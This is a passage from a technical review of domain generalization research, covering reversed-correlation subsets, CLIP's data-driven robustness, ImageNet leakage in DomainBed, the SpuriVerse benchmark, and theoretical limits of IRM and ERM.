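Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most showed the linear relation between accuracy before and after a shift. They list only a few well-specified datasets and suggest looking for more among natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change the relation between features and labels. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that they also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments. In the same article, co-author Sanmi Koyejo describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung partly by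 the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the model on patients who have not yet been treated would remove that clue.

*OoD-Bench* independently supports the argument, since it estimated correlation shift to be close to zero in the DomainBed datasets of real images that it measured. Ties on those datasets are still evidence about the shifts they do contain, such as new drawing styles and camera locations. Whether the benchmarks are misspecified depends on what they are used for, and someone who expects only such shifts can learn a lot from them.

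The absence of a line does not reliably indicate a good benchmark either. On Camelyon17, much of the scatter comes from variation between training runs. Whether a line appears also depends on which models researchers include. Miller and colleagues saw no clear trend on Camelyon17, but a later study with 944 models, many of them pretrained, found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 at two held-out hospitals. A wide range of accuracies can produce a strong overall correlation even if the best models do not follow the trend.

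### Searching for subsets where the line reverses

That later study also looked for reversals inside test sets that show the line as a whole. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce a search method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source domains and measure their ID accuracy.
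2. Record which models classify each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and give each OOD example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible.
5. Measure the correlation again using models that played no part in the search.

The fourth step minimizes

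$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where both accuracies are on the probit scale and the penalty keeps the subset near the chosen size. The table shows the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation below −0.3. The last column uses rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

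| Dataset | Correlation on the full test set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |

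The largest reversed subset contained 30% of the test images on VLCS and 6% on PACS. Only the chest X-rays had a reversed subset larger than half the test set. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but the reversal at hospital 5 disappears under that measure.

### Could the search create the reversals?

A search over thousands of examples will almost always find some on which the less accurate models did better by chance. Testing on new models guards against this, and random subsets of the same size still showed a strong positive correlation. On the chest X-rays, the reversal also held when the search and the test used models from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The models therefore share real patterns of error.

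The size of a subset is a poor measure of how many examples cause the reversal. Suppose two models are tested on 100 images. Only model A is right on 20, only model B is right on 10, and they agree on the other 70, so A leads by 10 images. Removing the 20 images that only A classified correctly leaves 80, on which A trails by 10. This reversed subset contains 80% of the test set, although A did worse than B on only 10% of the test set. OODSelect can similarly fill a large subset with images that have little effect on the correlation, so the 77% for chest X-rays does not mean that better models did worse on 77% of the patients.

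Wrong labels are another possible explanation, and testing on new models cannot rule it out. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labeled "finding", better models will more often predict no finding, and the test will count this as an error. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that general difficulty is not the cause, because the most misclassified examples usually gave correlations near zero. In their detailed results, however, the 7,500 most misclassified chest X-rays gave a correlation of −0.44, which label errors could produce.

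Vision-language models provide some evidence against label errors as the explanation. When these models were not trained on the source data, their accuracies on the ID data and on the selected subsets were positively correlated, at 0.62 or higher on the five datasets reported. If wrong labels were the cause, the better vision-language models should also have done worse on the subsets. The positive correlation fits the idea that training on the source data taught the other models features that fail on these subsets. The evidence is limited because vision-language models without fine-tuning can perform close to chance on medical images, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that these models may have seen the datasets during pretraining.

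It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the subset had a label for certain pleural conditions, compared with 61% of the full test set. The mix of sexes and races also differed. Using language models to describe the natural-image subsets gave inconsistent results. The conference abstract says the line "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, while the preprint says it "is often" one. The experiments support the more cautious "can be". Running the same search on ID test data would help show how much of the effect comes from the shift.

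### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

Someone with unlabeled target data could try to estimate a model's target accuracy directly instead of assuming that the line holds. One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. If the model is 90% accurate on them, 90% of them exceed the threshold. If 70% of the target examples exceed the same threshold, the predicted target accuracy is 70%.

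*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, measuring how well each method's predictions rank models by their true accuracy. Many methods worked well on artificial damage such as noise and blur, which earlier papers had mostly used for testing. They did worse on changes of image style, especially complex ones. When the shift came from how people had collected the data, fewer than half of the methods worked well, except on NICO++, where almost all of them ranked models accurately despite large changes in background.

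The weak results include CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10. Miller and colleagues found $R^2$ values above 0.99 on all four, so ID accuracy alone would have ranked the models in their collection almost perfectly. The two studies used different models, and a narrower range of accuracies would make ranking harder. Still, unlabeled target data does not guarantee a better choice of model than ordinary source validation, and these methods cannot yet reliably detect when source validation will fail.

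### How far the objections help specialized methods

The controlled comparisons do not depend on the line existing. CORAL and ERM would still be close on DomainBed if every line turned out to be an artifact. But the objections weaken the argument from these similar results that spurious correlations are harmless or that no objective can reduce reliance on them.

Specialized methods do have some wins on tests with a known spurious correlation, as on Spawrious. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports another win on Colored MNIST. With 500 training examples, OOD accuracy was 69.0% for ERM, 72.0% for IRM and 74.5% for an adversarial method aimed at color. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0% and 91.5%. The adversarial method's lead over ERM shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5 as ERM improved. ERM's 90.0% also shows that this test was much milder than the original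 Colored MNIST.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several specialized algorithms can in theory learn invariant features despite noisy labels. Its experiments with added label noise on synthetic and real datasets found no clear evidence that this property generally improves performance. In the WILDS comparison, CORAL and IRM also did not beat ERM on Camelyon17, where models often depart from the linear trend between accuracy before and after the shift.

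Switching to benchmarks designed around spurious correlations would not be enough to show whether domain generalization methods beat standard training. Bell and colleagues set out three requirements for such a benchmark to be meaningful and found that some existing benchmarks did not evaluate methods meaningfully. They also judged several methods too unreliable for widespread use.

When accuracy before a shift is inversely correlated with accuracy after it, specialized methods can beat ERM, but training-domain validation rejects the better networks, as it did with IRM on Colored MNIST. To benefit, a method also needs a selection rule that accepts lower source accuracy when it comes with higher accuracy after the shift.

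## Experiments on training data and pretraining

Changing the training data has often raised OOD accuracy more than changing the training objective, but some of the gain comes from training data that include examples similar to the target domain. In DomainBed, using a larger network pretrained on ImageNet helped more than any specialized method. The best-studied case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP's accuracy drops about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for ordinary ImageNet networks.

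### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification and the contrastive loss. They compared models by effective robustness rather than raw accuracy.

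To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the photographs with this text, and trained the same type of image network on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. On most shifts, both kinds of model had similar effective robustness. Starting CLIP's training from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

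The captions were also a poor substitute for labels. CLIP scored 31.5% on ImageNet after training on the full captions and 50.5% when each caption was just "A photo of a" followed by the class name. Ordinary training with class labels gave 48.7%.

A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Training CLIP on this collection does make it more robust. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class.

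| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then class names | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model had about the same effective robustness as CLIP, although its training used the captions only to find class names.

The prompts and the loss mattered little. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, those that increased effective robustness did so only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had almost no effective robustness. To judge the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that training on a random subset moves a model along the line but not off it.

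Fang et al. (2022) conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the choice of training images, and they attribute the effect to the images' greater diversity. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and no experiment varied diversity alone. Later work also found that rich captions add some robustness.

### CLIP retrained without drawings

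Training on web images could help because varied photographs lead to more general features, or because the web contains many drawings and paintings like those in the tests. An earlier study removed near-duplicates of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 11 million drawings and other artistic renditions remained in that data.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the renditions themselves from the training data. They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M and labeled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether the image preserved fine texture. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and set them so that about 98% of the images they labeled natural or rendition would be labeled correctly. This produced collections of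 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Nearly two thirds of the images were too ambiguous to use.

They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because these also mixed natural images with renditions. In hand-labeled samples from DomainNet, DomainBed's largest dataset, 10% of the "paintings" were natural images and 11% of the "real" images were renditions, so its domains overlap somewhat.

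The table shows the average accuracy on the cleaned test sets of three CLIP models, each trained from scratch on 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that, on most rendition test sets, a model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on the same number of random web images, which included renditions. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding natural images did not close the gap. The researchers did not match the kinds of object in the two training sets, but the first model's accuracy on natural images stayed high, so missing objects are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

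Training on natural images helped somewhat with renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The model trained only on natural images was also as robust as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so renditions do not explain CLIP's advantage on new kinds of photograph. The web may also contain photographs like the ones in these three datasets, but this experiment did not test that.

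### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested whether web-trained models do well only on images like those in their training data. They designed six artificial distortions to produce images unlike anything on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, and tested 58 models and 19 people.

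The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions. They did far better than people when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, but people beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion. This is evidence of real generalization, but it doesn't isolate the effect of web data, because the models also differed in size and architecture. The evidence that the distortions are new is also indirect. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the distortions are about 70 from LAION, compared with 40 for the ordinary blur and noise in ImageNet-C.

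Li and colleagues greatly improved a large CLIP network's accuracy on the six distortions by fine-tuning it on other photographs with the same distortions. Its average rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell by only 0.6 points.

### Dividing DomainBed by what CLIP had learned

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how far results on DomainBed depend on what a model learned in pretraining. For each test image $I$ they took the text $T$, "A photo of a" followed by the correct class, and calculated

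$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks before any fine-tuning. The score is high when CLIP already associates the image with its label.

This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on the source domains much better than an image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in LAION-400M did. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst-aligned images and almost perfect for the best-aligned ones. Having similar images in the pretraining data is therefore not enough for high accuracy if the model did not learn to connect them with the right label.

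Teterwak and colleagues then split DomainBed's five datasets of real images at a score of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.40, where the object's name was often written in the image. They trained each method on the full source domains and tested it on the two parts separately.

| Method | Well aligned | Badly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
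| **ERM** | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood keeps its weights and outputs close to those of the original CLIP. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new general features from the source domains.

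The table also shows that the best methods beat ERM by about 10 points on the badly aligned images, not much less than their lead of almost 14 on the well-aligned ones. Protecting what CLIP had learned therefore helped even where CLIP had learned the label poorly. CORAL scored below ERM on both parts, so its penalty on domain differences did not make up for weak pretraining. (Each method used its authors' recommended settings, so the comparison is less even than DomainBed's.)

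Low alignment partly reflects how hard an image is. Badly aligned images tended to show smaller objects, and even the model trained on the target domain scored 15 points lower on them. CLIPood fell by almost 28 points, so more than half of its drop could come from difficulty that training on the target domain would not remove.

The remaining shortfall is also concentrated in one dataset. On the badly aligned images of Terra Incognita, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on the target domain scored 83.2%. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the average gap between the two models. On the badly aligned images of OfficeHome, CLIPood did slightly better than the model trained on the target domain.

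### Making CLIP forget a domain

Retraining a model like CLIP without one domain takes a lot of compute. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, instead tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained its image network until a classifier could not reliably tell DomainNet images from random noise. At the same time, they trained CLIP on 595,000 captioned web images to preserve its other knowledge. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) offers some support for this approach, finding that making CLIP forget part of ImageNet had a similar effect to never training it on that part.

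The forgetting was incomplete. It lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.9% to 45.5%, but it also lowered average accuracy on 33 other datasets from 51.1% to 45.5%. Son and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on ImageNet, with and without the captioned images, and tested it on the 33 datasets again.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet only | ImageNet and captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.6 | 49.0 |
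| Domain-adversarial | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6 | 52.1 |

CLIP-DCA, the paper's own method, trains one output of the image network to recognize image style and makes the output used for classification uncorrelated with that output. Trained on ImageNet alone, it gained 5.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Adding captioned images to ordinary fine-tuning gained slightly more, 5.4 points, and the two changes together gained 8.5.

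CLIP-DCA also uses extra data: 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. But learning to recognize the styles without also separating style from classification hardly helped (49.1%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning). The new objective therefore accounts for some of the improvement, and it added to the benefit of better data. Domain-adversarial training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in both columns.

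### Does ImageNet pretraining leak information?

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* makes a similar criticism of DomainBed's ResNet-50, which is pretrained on ImageNet. Several of DomainBed's hidden domains consist of photographs of everyday things, as ImageNet does, so the pretraining may give the model information about the test.

The main evidence comes from comparing full fine-tuning with training only the last layer. Last-layer training relies more on the pretrained features and less on the source domains. On OfficeHome, it scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for full fine-tuning. On PACS, the two were about equal when photographs were the hidden domain, but when sketches were hidden, last-layer training scored 45.9% and full fine-tuning scored 77.1%. Last-layer training generally did relatively better on domains that resembled ImageNet.

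This shows that pretrained features matter a great deal on these tests. It is weaker evidence of leakage, because full fine-tuning can also damage good features, as it did with CLIP.

With networks pretrained on ImageNet images without labels, full fine-tuning again beat last-layer training, which the paper takes as a sign of less leakage. But the frozen features of these networks worked poorly. Last-layer training on OfficeHome scored 43.4% with the best label-free ResNet-50 and 7.5% with the worst, so it would probably have lost its advantage even if leakage had no effect.

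The paper recommends changing the usual protocol to start from networks pretrained without labels, or from random weights when the dataset is large enough. It also recommends testing each trained network on several hidden domains, because it is harder to tune one network to several domains at once. In experiments on DomainNet and NICO++, testing on three domains instead of one reduced the advantage of oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

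The table shows some average accuracies on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet under the old protocol and the new one.

| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| **ERM** | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
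| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |

Some rankings changed considerably. RSC rose from seventh of ten methods to second, and SagNet fell from fourth to ninth. The paper reports that the new rankings agree better with those from training with random weights, with rank correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the old ranking. With only ten methods, these correlations are imprecise. Many of the rank changes also come from very small differences, especially with the vision transformer, where six of the seven methods in the table are within a point of each other.

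### Better data or an easier test

The CLIP experiments support two compatible claims. Better data improve robustness more than better algorithms do, and web-trained models look robust because their training data already cover the test domains. The retrained CLIP models show that both claims are largely true for drawings and paintings, since adding renditions to the training data was very effective because it made the training data more like the test data.

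Whether a result counts as generalization matters less to someone who knows what the model will face. A museum that wants to classify sketches, for example, can add sketches to the training data. The question matters more when nobody can foresee the target domain, or when similar images are rare on the web. On Terra Incognita's wildlife photographs, CLIP scored 33.2% without fine-tuning and CLIPood reached 58.5%, far below the 92.4% of a model trained on the target domain.

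Familiar test domains could also have hidden the advantages of specialized methods by leaving them little to improve. If so, the advantages should appear when pretraining helps less, but the evidence for this is mixed. CORAL scored 1.2 points below ERM on the badly aligned images, and domain-adversarial training did not help CLIP after it had partly forgotten DomainNet. With label-free pretraining, CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 1.3 to 2.1 points on ResNet-50 but shrank to 0.1 on the vision transformer. The same change took RSC from 0.6 points behind ERM to 2.2 ahead on ResNet-50. Leakage may therefore have hidden gains of a couple of points for some methods, but there is no sign in these experiments that it hid large ones.

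### Training on many spurious correlations

Most spurious correlations are unknown in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether training on many known correlations helps with others. They started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then looked for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as concluding that someone with ski poles is skiing when the person is walking.

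To confirm the cause, Yang and colleagues generated twenty images for each question, ten with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 spurious correlations, each with one real image and ten generated ones.

None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the real images, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models tested, scored 29.0% on them and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. These scores do not measure how often such errors occur, because every question came from GPT-4o's mistakes. Newer models may do better.

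Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested them on correlations left out of the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Real images with misleading features | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
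| Generated images with misleading features | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated images raised accuracy on unseen correlations by about 40 points, far more than specialized objectives have gained on most tests of spurious correlation. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on unseen correlations.

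Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and look at the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had depended on shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to reject whichever answer the most striking feature suggests. That answer was wrong for every misleading image in training and in the test, but it is often right on ordinary questions. Separating the two explanations would require test images in which the same feature points to the correct answer, such as a person with ski poles who really is skiing. The test set is also small, with about 25 real images.

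Prompting achieved part of the improvement without any training. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to list possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the real images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points.

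## Mathematical results on what can be learned for unseen domains

No algorithm can predict well in every possible new domain, because training data alone cannot determine the correct labels for inputs unlike any in the data. Success therefore depends on assumptions about how the domains are related. Mathematical results show which assumptions are enough, how many training domains IRM needs, and when ERM must do worse than an alternative.

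### Two targets that fit the same training data

Suppose that the source photographs all show cows and camels by day, and that the target photographs were all taken at night. Imagine two versions of the target that contain the same photographs. In version A every photograph has its true label, and in version B every label is the opposite. An algorithm that sees only source data produces the same classifier in both cases. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the photographs in version A, it is right on $1-a$ of them in version B, and its average accuracy is

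$$\tfrac12\,a+\tfrac12\,(1-a)=\tfrac12.$$

That is no better than random guessing, whatever the algorithm. Liu and colleagues used a similar pair of targets to show that no rule for choosing checkpoints always works. The argument here covers the whole learning process and applies equally to ERM and CORAL, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

The argument proves that an algorithm needs some assumption linking the source to the target, but it doesn't show that useful assumptions are false. The average gives equal weight to version A, which matches our world, and version B, in which every cow turns into a camel at night. Real cows keep their shape at night, so an algorithm that assumes this can do well in version A, and its failure in version B doesn't matter if version B never occurs.

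### A bound for domain adaptation

The best-known positive result concerns domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabeled target data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ from some class of classifiers and bound its target error $\epsilon_T(h)$ in terms of its source error $\epsilon_S(h)$:

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda.$$

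To define the divergence $d(S,T)$, take any two classifiers from the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. (When the divergence is an estimate from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

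To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. On the target, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most $\frac12 d(S,T)$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

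One can estimate the divergence from unlabeled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Domain-adversarial training uses a domain classifier in a similar way. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, and the bound is of little use when $\lambda$ is large. Colored MNIST is an example if color agrees with the label 90% of the time in the source domain and 10% of the time in the target domain.

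| Rule | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Shape | 25 | 40 | 50 | 115 | 25 |

The bound is correct but useless here, and it is lower for color, the worse rule. With fixed features, the divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every classifier, so minimizing the bound means minimizing source error, which is also ERM's objective. A method that learns its features can reduce the divergence, but $\lambda$ may rise if the features lose information about the label.

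*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the extra terms reflect a real limit on learning, not just a weakness of the proof. It studies three assumptions: the source and target inputs are similar, some classifier in the class has low error on both domains, and the rule that links inputs to labels is the same in both (covariate shift). Without labeled target data, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn successfully under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

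Two small examples show why. In the first, the source and target inputs are not similar. Every cow in the source domain is in pasture and every camel is in desert, while in the target domain the backgrounds are swapped. The correct rule could be to label images by animal or by background. Under either rule, one classifier is perfect in both domains, and the relationship between image and label is the same in both. The learner has the same labeled source images and unlabeled target images either way, so it cannot determine which rule is correct.

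In the second example, the two domains have similar inputs, but there may be no classifier that works well on both. The source contains the even numbers up to 1,000 and the target contains the odd ones. The classifiers can only split the numbers at a threshold. Any range contains nearly the same share of the even numbers as of the odd ones, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no number belongs to both domains. If every even number has the label 1, the odd numbers could all have the label 1 or all have the label 0.

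The impossibility paper also examined a popular remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

All these negative results apply to domain generalization too, because its learner has even less information than a domain adaptation learner. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, and the learner then needs no more labeled source data than in ordinary learning.

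### How many domains IRM needs

IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Arjovsky and colleagues gave a number of domains that is enough for this to work in a linear setting, but didn't show what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold in a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and it determines the average of two sets of hidden features:

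$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same relation to the label in every domain. The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ depend on the domain, so these features act as spurious. The learner receives an input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$ that in principle determines all the features, and it has unlimited data from $E$ training domains.

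If $f$ and the learned features are linear, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only invariant features if and only if

$$E>d_e,$$

apart from degenerate cases. With fewer domains, IRM can combine spurious features so that their changes cancel. Suppose there are two of them, color and background, each with a variance of 1. The table gives their means when $y=1$.

| Domain | Color | Background | Sum |
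|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second source | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Possible third source | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Target with both links reversed | −2 | −1 | −3 |

For a feature with mean $ym$ and variance $v$, the best weight in a linear classifier is $2m/v$. The best weight on color is 4 in the first source and 2 in the second, so color alone violates the IRM constraint. But the sum of color and background has a variance of 2 and a best weight of 3 in both sources, so it satisfies the constraint even though both features are spurious. A third source would rule out the sum, because its best weight there is 4, and no other combination of color and background is stable across all three domains.

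IRM also favors using the sum because this lowers the error in the source domains. If there is one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, a classifier that uses only this feature is wrong on 16% of examples in every domain. A classifier that also uses the sum is wrong on 1% of examples in the source domains, but on 93% in the target with both links reversed.

The sum alone would have a source error of only 1.7%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that when $E\le d_e$, there is a predictor that satisfies the constraint without using any invariant features. This predictor has a lower error than the best invariant predictor in every domain where its combined spurious signal is strong enough.

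Photographs probably contain many more spurious features than any benchmark has domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the same of most complex data, and they consider having more domains than spurious features ($E>d_e$) unlikely in practice.

### The nonlinear case

More training domains may not help at all when the features can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a featurizer by drawing a ball around the typical spurious features of each training domain, large enough to contain almost all of that domain's examples. The featurizer outputs only the invariant features for examples inside these balls. For examples outside, it also outputs the spurious features, and the classifier uses them just as ERM would.

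On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\min\{\varepsilon-1,\ (\varepsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious features and $\varepsilon=2$, this is less than four in a million. The IRM penalty is then also close to zero, since it shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. In a new domain far enough from all the training domains, nearly every example lies outside the balls, and the predictor does the same as ERM. If the links between spurious features and label reverse strongly enough, its error is close to 97.5% or higher.

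The authors conclude that IRM generalizes only to domains similar to those in training, where ERM should also do reasonably well. They extend the results to several later objectives, including one that penalizes differences in loss between domains. But the theorem only proves that a bad solution with a tiny penalty exists, and training may not find it. In DomainBed, some IRM networks learned to rely much less on color.

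### A flaw in the practical version of IRM

The constraint that people use in practice is also weaker than the original. It checks only whether multiplying the model's output by a constant would reduce the loss in some domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how the weaker constraint can fail in a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. Color disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. The squared loss in the test domain is 0.18 for the ideal IRM solution, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the solution that satisfies the weaker constraint.

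That solution relies on color more than ERM does, and increasing the penalty $\lambda$ moves the model toward it. Adding any number of training domains in which color doesn't match the label less than 28% of the time leaves the solution unchanged. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images built this way, IRM did about as well as ERM, so it failed less badly in practice than in theory.

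They also prove a more encouraging result for the original constraint. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the domains vary smoothly (the probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters), then almost any two training domains are enough to identify every invariance that holds across all domains. This does not contradict the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose model has continuous inputs, because Kamath and colleagues' proof requires infinitely many training domains in that case. However, because of sampling noise, two finite datasets almost never share exactly the same best classifier, so enforcing the constraint exactly can leave only a model that makes the same prediction for every input.

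### When low average error is the wrong goal

Other theorems count against ERM. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) compares two rules. The first has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and the second has no errors in half the domains and an error of 0.5 in the other half. ERM chooses the second rule because its average error is lower, at 0.25. In a two-class task, an error of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the model would be useless to a hospital in the half with errors.

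ERM's choice is still correct for someone who wants the fewest errors in total. Dwork and colleagues instead want to keep the error below a threshold $\tau$ in nearly every new domain. They choose the rule with the lowest maximum error over the training domains, as Group DRO does with losses.

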